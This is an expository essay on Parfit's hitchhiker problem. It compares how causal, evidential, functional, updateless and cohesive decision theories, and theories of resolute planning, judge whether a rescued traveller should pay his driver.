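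Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, any more than we can believe whatever we like, because an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes two readings of this limit. Perhaps no attitude formed under these conditions counts as an intention. Or perhaps nobody could form the intention rationally, but they could still acquire it in some other way, such as hypnosis. On the second reading, a traveller who deceived himself about what he would do could still get past a lie detector.

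Michael Bratman turns this into a rule about rational intention, which Holton calls the linking principle: you shouldn't form an intention if you now believe that you ought rationally to abandon it when the time comes. If the traveller thinks he ought to keep the money once he is in town, he can't rationally intend to pay, which is why the sophisticated traveller can only bluff. The resolute traveller can accept the principle too, because he thinks a good plan can make paying rational and so denies that he ought to keep the money. The toxin puzzle therefore doesn't refute McClennen, since Kavka assumes that you will have no reason to drink, which McClennen and Gauthier deny. But the encyclopedia reports no wide agreement that drinking the toxin is rational, and many people find the idea completely counterintuitive.

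The billionaire's scanner checks only whether you sincerely intend to drink the toxin. If you had that intention at midnight and changed your mind at breakfast, you would keep the million. A driver who can only detect lies would likewise take a traveller who sincerely intends to pay, even if he later changes his mind. A driver who predicts what the traveller will do takes him only if she expects him to pay. Even then, the payment doesn't cause the rescue, because she has to decide before he pays.

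This gives defenders of paying a stronger case in the hitchhiker story than in Kavka's. In the toxin story, you look for evidence that past recipients won the money only when they went on to drink, but you find that you are the first to get the offer, or that past winners drank less often than past losers. If the driver predicts payment well, you would find evidence linking rescue to payment, because most of the people she rescues would pay.

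### Would the traveller regret paying?

Bratman thinks plans deserve some stability, but for more practical reasons than McClennen's. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) points out that people have too little time and attention to keep reconsidering everything from scratch. They also need to predict what they will do so that they can coordinate with others and with their own later projects.

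Bratman adds a no-regret condition to decide when you should stick to a plan you now prefer to abandon. As Holton states it, the condition is that you would be glad at the end if you stuck to the plan, and would regret abandoning it.

This works well for temptation. Suppose someone wants to save for retirement, but whenever it is time to save, they would rather spend the money on one more small treat. If they always give in, they will reach old age without savings and regret it, whereas they will be glad if they stick to the plan. So Bratman can say that they should save, even though right now they would rather spend.

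The traveller's case is different because his rescue is already complete when he has to decide whether to pay, so paying would only leave him $1,000 poorer. He can be very glad that he planned to pay, but the test is whether he would be glad to have followed through. A purely self-interested traveller would not, so paying fails the test. By the linking principle, if he can foresee this in the desert, he can't rationally intend to pay, and the driver will probably leave him there.

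Most real people would feel guilty about cheating someone who had saved their life, and would regret it later. But if the traveller cares about this, he may prefer to pay, and then he needs no special theory of plans to justify paying.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, also appeals to later regret, but to regret at having trusted one's own intention. This seems more favourable to paying, because the traveller can be glad that he trusted his intention in the desert, where doing so got him a lift. But it is harder to see why he should keep trusting it in town, where doing so can only cost him money.

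Failing the regret test doesn't prove that an act is irrational. Holton describes Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with. He keeps changing his mind, and everyone loses trust in him. Clearly he should commit to one of them and stick to it. But if he is naturally contented, he will have no regrets whatever he does, and if he is naturally discontented, he will have regrets either way. In both cases, sticking to one commitment fails the test, although it is rational. But it is rational for Yuri because constancy will make all their lives better from now on, whereas the traveller has nothing further to gain from paying.

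### Hedden's view that only the present matters

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden denies that rationality requires any special loyalty to your earlier self. He defends two principles. The first is that the attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on your attitudes at other times, though they can depend on them indirectly if your past has affected your present state of mind. The second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in deciding what to think as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

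In one argument, Hedden imagines a teletransporter that destroys a woman's body in New York and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original woman. But we can use each copy's evidence to work out what she ought to believe, without settling that question. Hedden concludes that rational requirements shouldn't mention personal identity. He also argues that being rational means responding sensibly to your own perspective on the world, which consists of your present mental state.

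That paper deals only with belief, but the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hedden's later book, *Reasons without Persons*, describes the view as covering action too. Suppose two copies of the traveller arrived in town. If people should carry out their own earlier plans, we couldn't work out who should pay until we knew which copy, if either, had made the plan. On Hedden's view, we don't need to know this, because each copy should do what makes sense given what they now believe and want. If they are self-interested and know that the rescue is over, that means keeping the money.

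DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies the view to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent before the prediction and the agent looking at the full boxes have the same values but are different decision-makers with different evidence. The earlier agent should bind the later one to take a single box if it can. If the earlier agent merely intends to one-box, the later agent isn't obliged to follow through, just as one person's endorsement of a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. The earlier agent wins if the predictor expects one-boxing, but the later agent gains nothing by one-boxing.

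This can seem too extreme, since almost everything we do takes time. The review gives the example of getting a degree, which seems to require a lasting commitment to a subject. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes between forming an intention and acting on it, so the later self has the same reasons as the earlier one. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) objects that at least one norm does extend over time, namely that people with partial plans ought to fill in the details. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the traveller should carry out his plan, because the plan has no missing details.

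### Binding, and acting as if bound

If plans alone don't make paying rational, the traveller would benefit from being able to bind himself. Arntzenius and colleagues use a story about Eve to show how valuable this can be. Satan divides an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has decided about all of them within an hour. She likes apple, but she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. If she is sure that her choice about one piece won't affect her choices about the others, she is always better off taking the piece in front of her, so she takes them all.

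The philosopher Christopher Meacham assigns utilities to the story. The whole apple is worth 1 and expulsion is worth −10, so Eve ends up with −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her with 0. An ordinary plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because when the next piece arrives she can still change her mind and has good reason to. She needs to make it impossible for herself to continue.

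Schwarz, in a post on binding, takes the lesson to be that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion. They say that rational people should welcome this ability, but that lacking it isn't a defect in their rationality. People who lack it suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". A causal decision theorist can say the same about the traveller who dies in the desert.

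Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to this defence, which relies on what he calls the Binding Principle, that a bad result for agents who can't bind themselves doesn't count against a decision theory if agents who can bind themselves would avoid it. Meacham answers that a traveller who could sign a binding contract would have an extra option, and so would face a different problem. Avoiding the bad result there would be a good excuse for the theory if no theory could save a traveller who can't bind himself, but some theories can.

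To show this, Meacham constructs one. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(strategy) = the sum, over all possible worlds, of ic(world if strategy) × iu(world),

where ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities and iu for their initial utilities. Cohesive decision theory tells the agent to find the strategy with the highest total and do whatever it prescribes in their present situation. In effect, they should do what they would have bound themselves to do.

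In the evidential version, the "if" means "given that the agent follows this strategy". The traveller's initial probabilities leave open whether the driver will take him, so a strategy that includes paying has an expected value of −$10,990 and one that includes refusing has an expected value of −$990,000. He should therefore pay, even once he is in town. Unlike the theories of McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman, this one doesn't require him to have made a plan in the desert or to have special willpower. A traveller who was unconscious when the driver read his face should still pay.

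Several people asked Meacham why anyone should be guided by their initial probabilities when they now know more. He replies that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities, this objection assumes the theory under dispute. The agent's present knowledge still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge. This reply answers the charge that the theory ignores evidence, but it doesn't give the traveller, once in town, a positive reason to care about chances he knows are past.

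Meacham doesn't claim that cohesive decision theory is correct, and he mentions some of its drawbacks. For example, it tells an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar to go there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink if she goes. It is also unclear which probabilities count as initial. Using the first ones a person ever had seems arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the ones they ought to have had with no evidence.

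In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz denies that if it is rational to bind oneself to a plan, it is also rational to deliberately choose as if bound. Someone who has really bound themselves to take one box makes no decision when the time comes, but blindly carries out the plan. So a rational agent might end up taking one box, although nobody could rationally decide to take it. Under cohesive and functional decision theory, the agent instead chooses that act deliberately.

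Schwarz also doubts that binding oneself in advance to one-boxing is always beneficial. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this case, but committed one-boxers who do so get $1,000, while committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Whether the commitment is worth making depends on which problem one is more likely to face. This is no objection to a traveller binding himself while talking to the driver, because he already knows which problem he faces. It does count against telling everyone to become someone who pays before they know anything about the drivers they will meet.

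### If precommitting is rational, is paying rational?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue directly from the rationality of precommitment. They discuss transparent boxes, but treat the hitchhiker case as equivalent. If it is rational to precommit to something, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Applied to the traveller, the argument goes like this:

1. In the desert, it is rational for the traveller to bind himself to pay.
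2. The driver treats a traveller who will reliably pay without being bound just as well as a bound one, and he avoids the cost of binding himself.
3. So in the desert, it is rational for him to want to be someone who will reliably pay without being bound.
4. So in town, it is rational for him to pay.

A causal decision theorist can accept the argument up to the traveller's wish to be a reliable payer. Critics reject the step from that wish to the claim that he should pay in town. Being predictable matters in the desert because it affects what the driver does, but once the traveller is in town, he can no longer influence the driver's prediction.

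Suppose the traveller has signed a contract that fines him $5,000 if he doesn't pay the driver $1,000. Once he is in town, paying costs him less than refusing, so he should pay according to every theory discussed here. A traveller without the contract loses nothing by refusing. The driver may have been equally confident that each would pay, but they face different choices in town, and a reason for one to pay isn't automatically a reason for the other.

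Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, makes the inference look more natural. In the desert, he would be willing to set up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay. Why not skip the bomb and just pay? Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, likewise suggests that costly precommitment may be needlessly roundabout, but bases this on the possibility that resoluteness is rational. If resoluteness isn't rational, the traveller can't replace the bomb with a resolution to pay.

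DiGiovanni answers Carlsmith with another story. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless. The driver demands that she burn $5. It would be odd to ask why your mother doesn't just burn the money, because burning it can't help save you. On the time-slice view, it is equally odd to ask why your later self doesn't just pay. But the driver rescued you because of a prediction about what you would do, not about what your mother would do. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this link between the prediction and your choice is the whole reason to pay, so the analogy will only persuade people who already think the link stops mattering once the rescue is over.

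Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. CDT tells people to stop following it in future problems of this kind, if they can, but to continue in any that are already under way. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Meacham agrees that it counts against a theory if it doesn't recommend itself, except when the person using it expects to forget things, change their values or fail to follow it. None of these exceptions applies to the traveller, so CDT does have a problem here. But Meacham treats it as one consideration among several, and thinks some form of standard decision theory might still be the most plausible overall.

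Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the argument from precommitment has force because their theory's followers achieve higher utility. If binding oneself produced more utility, they would plausibly endorse that instead. The argument therefore gives no independent support to the step that critics reject, from the best way to be in the desert to the rational act in town. That step requires already accepting that a decision procedure's success makes the acts it produces rational.

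## How does functional decision theory conclude that one should pay?

Functional decision theory (FDT) offers a more direct argument for paying that doesn't rely on promises, plans or contracts. Once he is in town, a traveller who follows FDT weighs paying against refusing, as a follower of CDT or EDT would, but he finds that paying has the higher expected utility because he has a different view of what he is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, a set of rules that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. The traveller should ask which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. The driver's prediction depends on the same function, so he has to take her prediction into account even though she made it hours ago.

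### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any signal travels back to the driver, so the traveller need not believe he can change the past. They explain the dependence with an analogy. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world, built to different designs, both add 6288 and 1048. If you see one of them display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. Neither calculator affects the other. They agree because they are computing the same sum. Either of them might malfunction, which makes the inference less certain but still reasonable.

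Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two things that compute, or accurately represent, the same function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, if someone in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, a different display would have led to a different note. Mere correlation doesn't count. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

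This distinction lets a follower of FDT take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the story where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The predictor bases her prediction on how the agent reasons, but whether the agent has the gene doesn't depend on that reasoning, so abstaining wouldn't help prevent cancer.

In the hitchhiker case, the driver is like the second calculator. She doesn't need an exact copy of the traveller's mind. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives the example of Death, who finds people by looking them up in an accurate appointment book. Death may know nothing about how they think, but the book's entries still depend on what they decide. In Arbital's version of the hitchhiker case, the traveller's procedure for deciding what to do in town determines both whether he pays and what the driver reads in his face.

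FDT recommends paying only when the driver's decision depends on how the traveller himself would decide. The driver's accuracy is not enough, because he could be accurate by relying on a trait that payers tend to have. Levinstein and Soares imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes, because her reasoning doesn't affect the prediction. Similarly, suppose the driver takes anyone wearing a wedding ring and leaves everyone else, and that this happens to identify payers 99% of the time. A follower of FDT wearing a ring would get a lift and keep the $1,000.

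### The three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT in the same form. Each tells the agent to choose the act *a* for which one of these expressions is largest:

EDT: E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a )

CDT: E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

FDT: E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )

V is the utility of the outcome. E is its expected value according to the agent's probabilities, P, on the supposition after the vertical bar. ACT is what the agent does, and *a* is one of the available acts. OBS is what the agent observes, and *x* is the observation they have made, such as "I am in town".

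The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a graph, G, whose arrows show what depends on what. To work out do(ACT = pay), the agent sets the act to "pay", follows the arrows leading out of it, and recalculates everything they reach, leaving everything else unchanged. EDT has no "do" because it treats the act as evidence, which can change the probability of anything correlated with it.

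In the last formula, FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure, given those probabilities, that graph and that observation. The graph now includes logical as well as causal dependence, so arrows run from the procedure's output to the act and to any accurate prediction of the act. Levinstein and Soares summarize the method as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent imagines its procedure giving a different output and works out how both the act and the prediction would change.

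The formulas also treat the observation differently. EDT and CDT include "OBS = x" in the supposition, so a traveller who sees the town considers only cases in which he is in town. FDT treats the observation only as an input to the procedure. When the traveller sees the town, he uses FDT to decide what to do in town, but he still counts the cases in which he never gets there.

If the procedure in fact outputs "pay", then supposing that it outputs "refuse" is a counterpossible, a "what if" about something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to reason about counterpossibles, but here the story specifies what the driver would do.

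### What changes when the traveller imagines refusing

The example usually assumes a fee of $1,000, a loss of $1,000,000 from dying, and a driver whose predictions are right 99% of the time. The traveller is already in town. To apply FDT, he hypothetically sets his decision procedure's output for this situation first to "pay", then to "refuse".

| | Output set to "pay" | Output set to "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
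| Driver's accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that she predicts payment | 99% | 1% |
| Chance that he gets to town | 99% | 1% |
| What he loses if he gets there | $1,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss | $10,990 | $990,000 |

So he pays. A follower of CDT would change only the fourth row, putting the chance of being in town at 100% in both columns, and would conclude that refusing saves him $1,000.

The expected losses are the same as those for the two policies before the driver decides. Unusually, the traveller still uses them in town. When he considers refusing, he supposes that he would probably have died in the desert, although he can see that he didn't.

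Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the traveller knows where he is. They distinguish what an agent believes from the hypothetical situations it constructs to compare options, which they liken to notes on scratch paper. The traveller can be certain that he is in town and also think that he probably wouldn't be if his procedure had recommended refusing to pay.

They consider the objection that someone in Newcomb's problem who is almost sure of being a one-boxer, and therefore that the box is full, should now take both boxes. Similarly, the traveller is evidently a payer and has already been driven to town, so why shouldn't he keep the money? They reply that to refuse, he would have to be running a different procedure, one that outputs "refuse", and the driver would probably have noticed. They compare the causal decision theorist to someone who imagines a working calculator displaying 3159 for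 6288 + 1048, while holding fixed that the sum is 7336.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT's hypotheticals are no more realistic. Under CDT, someone who faces a perfect predictor and asks "What if I did the other thing?" has to imagine that the predictor made a mistake. This is a good reply when the predictor is perfect, but it is weaker against a driver who is wrong one time in a hundred. A refuser who gets to town is then unusual but possible, and a causal decision theorist can describe him without contradicting anything in the story. So the traveller needs a further reason to weigh the options by how often each kind of person gets to town, when he already knows he is there.

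### Choosing a whole policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) also concludes that one should pay, but by slightly different reasoning. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives an input and must choose an output. Any program that runs the same algorithm on the same input will produce the same output, and so will any logically equivalent algorithm. The agent should therefore choose the output whose consequences it likes best, counting its effects everywhere these computations run. UDT has no separate step in which the agent revises its probabilities after an observation.

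LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one with the best policy, as judged by its prior beliefs. Dai's first version didn't quite achieve this, because it chose the output for each observation separately. In LessWrong's example, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent using the first version will take $10 if it expects its simulated counterpart to take $10. The revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to heads and tails together and always takes $20.

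McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised rule as a formula:

EU(f) = the sum, over all possible histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E).

Here *f* is a policy, E is a complete possible history, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows *f*, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, waits for an observation, and does what the policy prescribes.

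Only one observation requires a decision from the traveller, so he has two policies to compare, paying in town and refusing. Their totals are again −$10,990 and −$990,000. He gets the same result whether he does this calculation before he sets out, in the desert or in town, because it doesn't use his observations. Once he sees the town, he only has to look up what to do there under the better policy, which is to pay.

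FDT and UDT are very close here. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, but use the simpler version because the difference seems to matter only in some problems with several agents. According to LessWrong, UDT also evaluates consequences more as EDT does, without the graph that FDT uses. This makes no difference in the hitchhiker case, because the story gives the probabilities directly.

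### Paying needs only one of FDT's two departures from CDT

FDT's defenders ask us to accept two unfamiliar ideas at once, that one should choose a policy without taking one's observations as given, and that one's choice can have logical as well as causal consequences. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that these ideas are separable. Their graphs contain one node for the agent's act and another for the decision rule behind it, which fixes how the agent responds to each observation. Applied to the hitchhiker, the arrows are:

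```
Decision rule → driver's reading → town or desert → act
Decision rule → act
```

The driver's reading has to depend on the traveller's rule rather than on his act. If it depended on the act, the graph would contain a circle, because whether the traveller pays depends on whether he gets to town, which depends on the driver's reading. A driver who predicts what the traveller would do if she took him to town avoids the circle.

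A follower of CDT imagines changing the act. The act doesn't affect the driver's earlier reading of the traveller, so only the payment changes. If the traveller instead imagines changing his decision rule, the driver's reading changes too. But to conclude that he should pay, he must also stop taking it as given that he is in town. If he counts only the cases in which he gets there, the rule of paying loses $1,000 and the rule of refusing loses nothing. MacDermott and colleagues use "updatelessness" to mean selecting a decision rule without conditioning on what one has observed.

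An updateless version of CDT is enough to make the traveller pay. His disposition shows in his face, which the driver reads when deciding whether to take him, so it has an ordinary causal effect on whether he is rescued. If he evaluates his decision rule by its effects, without assuming that he has already been rescued, paying is again a much better rule than refusing. He doesn't need to suppose anything logically impossible or think of himself as an abstract function.

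The second idea matters when the agent's disposition doesn't cause the other party's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. The two can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

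In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the twins are programs compiled from the same source code. On the ordinary physical view, this common cause makes them alike, but changing one program's decision rule doesn't change the other's. An updateless causal decision theorist therefore defects, since defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Being updateless doesn't help, because there is no observation to ignore. But if the agent imagines the shared code producing a different rule, the rule changes in both programs. The agent then compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates.

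MacDermott and colleagues work out what six theories recommend in both kinds of case. They use Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where taking one box is equivalent to paying the driver:

| Theory | Pays the driver? | Cooperates with the twin? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No |
| EDT | No | Yes |
| FDT, but taking observations as given | No | Yes |
| Updateless CDT | Yes | No |
| Updateless EDT | Yes | Yes |
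| FDT | Yes | Yes |

A small change to the story would make logical dependence relevant to the hitchhiker as well. Suppose the driver never looks at the traveller, but once watched his psychological twin in the same situation and gives the traveller a ride only if the twin paid. The traveller's disposition has no effect on her decision, so an updateless causal decision theorist would refuse to pay, while a follower of FDT would still pay.

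Arbital's account appears to conflict with the third row of the table. It says that a "timeless" agent, who uses logical dependence without being updateless, survives. The agent reasons that if his procedure had output "refuse", he would have died in the desert. The conflict seems to come from how each account treats the traveller's observation that he is in town. In MacDermott and colleagues' formula, he imagines a different output while keeping his location fixed, so refusing looks better by $1,000. Arbital's agent may have updated his beliefs on seeing the town, but when he compares his options he lets the imagined output change where he is, so in practice he ignores the observation at the point where it would have led him to refuse.

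The real disagreement about the hitchhiker is over whether he should take his rescue as given when he compares his options. If he does, paying only loses him money. Someone who denies that he should can still think he ought to pay the driver who reads his face, even if they reject everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about logical dependence.

A causal decision theorist will also ask why the graph has only one node for the decision rule. That node represents both the disposition the driver saw in the desert and the rule the traveller now follows in town. If the traveller can still change his mind, the two are different, and changing the rule he follows now does not affect what the driver saw. Updateless CDT therefore uses ordinary causation, but only by having the traveller choose as though he could still affect the driver. CDT's defenders say he should have given up that perspective once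 he arrived.

### Would a rational traveller pay not to look?

Besides arguing from precommitment, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the value of information. They call it a commonplace of economic theory that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make them worse off. But followers of EDT sometimes expect this, and would pay to remain ignorant.

This could happen to the traveller. Suppose he passes out after the driver makes up her mind, then wakes with his eyes shut, not knowing whether he is in town or still in the desert. His phone asks him to approve a $1,000 payment to the driver, which will go through only if he is in town. As before, the driver has predicted with 99% accuracy whether he would pay.

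Under EDT, he should approve the payment while his eyes are shut. Approving would make him 99% sure that he is in town, with an expected loss of $10,990, while declining would make him 99% sure that he is still in the desert, with an expected loss of $990,000. But if he opens his eyes first and sees the town, approving is no longer evidence of anything good, so he declines.

Now suppose he knows all this about himself, and the driver could also predict whether he would look. Deciding to look would then be terrible news, because it would suggest she foresaw that he would look and refuse to pay. He should be willing to pay up to $979,010, the difference between the two expected losses, for a blindfold. A follower of FDT would pay nothing for the blindfold, because he approves the payment whether or not he can see.

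However, a follower of CDT wouldn't buy the blindfold either. Even blindfolded, he would decline to pay, because he reasons that approving the payment can't move him from the desert to the town. In this example, the argument counts against EDT but doesn't show that a causal decision theorist should pay.

The supposed commonplace is also open to dispute. The statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known proof of it in 1967. The idea is that someone who looks first can choose the best act for each thing they might see, while someone who doesn't look has to choose a single act for all of them. In symbols,

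the sum over e of P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max of the sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e),

where *e* is a possible observation and "max" picks out the best act *a*. But the same probabilities, P(e), appear on both sides. For the follower of EDT, the chance of being in town is 99% if he decides without looking and 1% if he looks first, so the proof doesn't apply to him. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false".

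Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, argue that the theorem may be false and that we should replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is rational only when it is a way of doing this. The follower of EDT will refuse to pay no matter what he sees, so looking wouldn't make his act depend on where he is. By this standard he has no reason to look, and his wish for a blindfold doesn't show that he is irrational.

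Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) criticize EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they don't think this kind of case is the best evidence against it. They discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. A follower of EDT pays, because they would take both boxes if they knew what was in the opaque one. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that paying is useful because it stops the agent from later making a choice they now think is bad. The agent would rather commit to taking one box if they could.

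They contrast this with John, whose captors have flipped a coin to decide whether to torture him. A light then flashes red for torture or green for release, and it is accurate 90% of the time. If John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, and his captors will then erase his memory of the round. Given that he always makes the same choice, paying makes a red light weaker evidence of torture, because he might have paid for it in an earlier round. He should pay under EDT, although no later decision depends on the light and paying does nothing to protect him. He should keep his dollar under both CDT and FDT.

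The traveller's blindfold is much more like the first case, because it is a way of binding himself to pay. The argument from the value of information therefore relies on the same step as the argument from precommitment. A causal or evidential decision theorist can agree that the traveller would benefit from being unable to see the town, and still say that he should keep the money once he sees it.

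## What is measured when a procedure is said to win?

Besides the arguments from precommitment and information, Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler one, the "argument from utility", which is that following FDT works. Travellers who follow it usually get out of the desert, while those who follow CDT or EDT usually die there. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask us to imagine learning that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They say supporters of every decision theory can agree that this would be great news, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. They argue that it would be strange if another theory were the correct account of rationality, since loving parents would then have to hide decision theory textbooks from their children.

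The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's earlier blog posts, including *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), which contains the slogan "Rational agents should WIN." Yudkowsky recommends looking first at who leaves with the most money and working out what is reasonable from that, instead of defining a reasonable choice and then finding that the people who make it end up poor. He adds that a rational person never envies someone merely for their choice, because the rational person could have made the same one.

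A year later, Yudkowsky worried that readers had misread the slogan as a promise that anyone who calls themselves a rationalist will succeed at everything. *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009) tentatively offers its title as a better phrase. "Systematized" excludes luck, such as winning the lottery. His point was that if people you consider irrational predictably do better than you, you should reconsider what you call rational. In a 2023 restatement, he describes winning more modestly, as a "sanity check" on how rational you can claim to have been.

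To use this check, we need to know who is winning. In the hitchhiker case, that depends on whom we count.

### Two thousand travellers

Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers are stranded in the desert. Each meets a driver who is right 99% of the time about both kinds of traveller. As before, the fee is $1,000 and dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

| | 1,000 payers | 1,000 refusers |
|---|---|---|
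| Reach town | 990 | 10 |
| Die in the desert | 10 | 990 |
| Pay the driver | 990 | 0 |
| Average loss, counting everyone in the desert | $10,990 | $990,000 |
| Average loss, counting only those who reach town | $1,000 | $0 |

If we count everyone who was in the desert, payers do far better, and each group's average loss matches the expected loss of its policy. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Parfit's desert "is stacked high with the corpses of such agents", and here 990 of the 1,000 corpses are refusers. But if we count only the people who reach town, refusers end up $1,000 better off than payers.

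Among hitchhikers who reach town, refusers do better than payers, and among those left in the desert, the two do equally badly. But refusers do much worse overall, because far more of them are left to die in the desert.

Usually it doesn't matter which of these ways we count. A doctor comparing two treatments for a broken leg looks at people with broken legs, not at everyone who went skiing. This is harmless as long as the treatment people would get doesn't affect who breaks a leg. In the hitchhiker case, what people would do in town has a large effect on who gets there.

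Someone who thinks the traveller should pay will say that counting only the people in town is like judging an investment strategy by the funds that haven't gone bankrupt. Someone who thinks he should refuse will say that the question is what to do in town, a choice the people who died in the desert never faced. They can agree on every number in the table while disagreeing about which average bears on whether paying is rational.

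Yudkowsky's test of envy doesn't settle this. A refuser dying in the desert may well envy the payers merely for their choice, but a payer in town who watches one of the ten lucky refusers spend the $1,000 can envy that refuser for the same reason. Yudkowsky could reply that refusing isn't enviable because people who refuse usually die. That is true among everyone who set out, but everyone now in town has survived.

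The daughter example has the same problem. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that the theory you would want your daughter to follow depends on what the world is like and on what you know. If people in her world burn followers of FDT at the stake, you would want her to follow any other theory. If she faces Newcomb's problem and you don't know what is in the opaque box, you would hope she follows EDT or FDT. But if you know what is in it and she doesn't, you would hope she follows CDT and takes both boxes.

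Suppose you hear that your daughter is stranded in the desert. You would hope that she is someone who would pay the driver. Then she phones from a café in town. If you care only about her interests, you would now hope that she keeps the $1,000. Learning that she would pay is great news only while you don't know whether the driver rescued her.

### Should we compare people who face the same problem?

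Schwarz makes a similar point about followers of FDT, who he says do worse than followers of CDT when both already face the same choice. But followers of FDT may face better choices in the first place, and Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this when it results from their own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should install in an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. He accepts that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better by this measure if they followed FDT.

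However, he doesn't think that average success in a population is the right test of a decision theory. In a comment from January 2019, he proposes comparing how well the theories do in many different decision problems, without asking how anyone came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test. For the hitchhiker, we could put equal numbers of payers and refusers in town, and each payer would end up $1,000 worse off than each refuser.

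We might not want to call someone irrational just because they faced worse options. Similarly, a surgeon who takes the sickest patients may lose more of them than a less skilled surgeon with healthier ones, so to compare the two fairly we would give them similar patients.

But a surgeon's skill doesn't normally make patients sick before they arrive, whereas the driver leaves most refusers in the desert because they would refuse to pay. With this driver, 99,000 refusers would have to be stranded for 990 to reach town, the same number as the payers in the table. Schwarz's test leaves out the other 98,010, who would die.

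A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that FDT still comes out ahead, because the situations where it does better are more likely than the ones where CDT does better. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. He still preferred his own test, but admitted that he couldn't prove it was more adequate.

### Six measures in one paper

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on one meaning of "achieving more utility". He quotes passages that suggest at least six, which have different implications for the hitchhiker:

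| What might count as winning | Who wins in the hitchhiker case? |
|---|---|
| Getting more utility over a lifetime | Payers, if they are likely enough to meet drivers like this one |
| Getting more on average if the problem is repeated | Payers if each repetition starts in the desert, refusers if it starts in town |
| Getting more "in expectation" | Payers by the probabilities they had in the desert, refusers by the ones they have in town |
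| Tending to get more in practice | It depends on what real drivers are like |
| Doing at least as well in every "fair" problem | It depends on what makes a problem fair |
| Doing well in possible situations other than the actual one | It depends on which situations we include |

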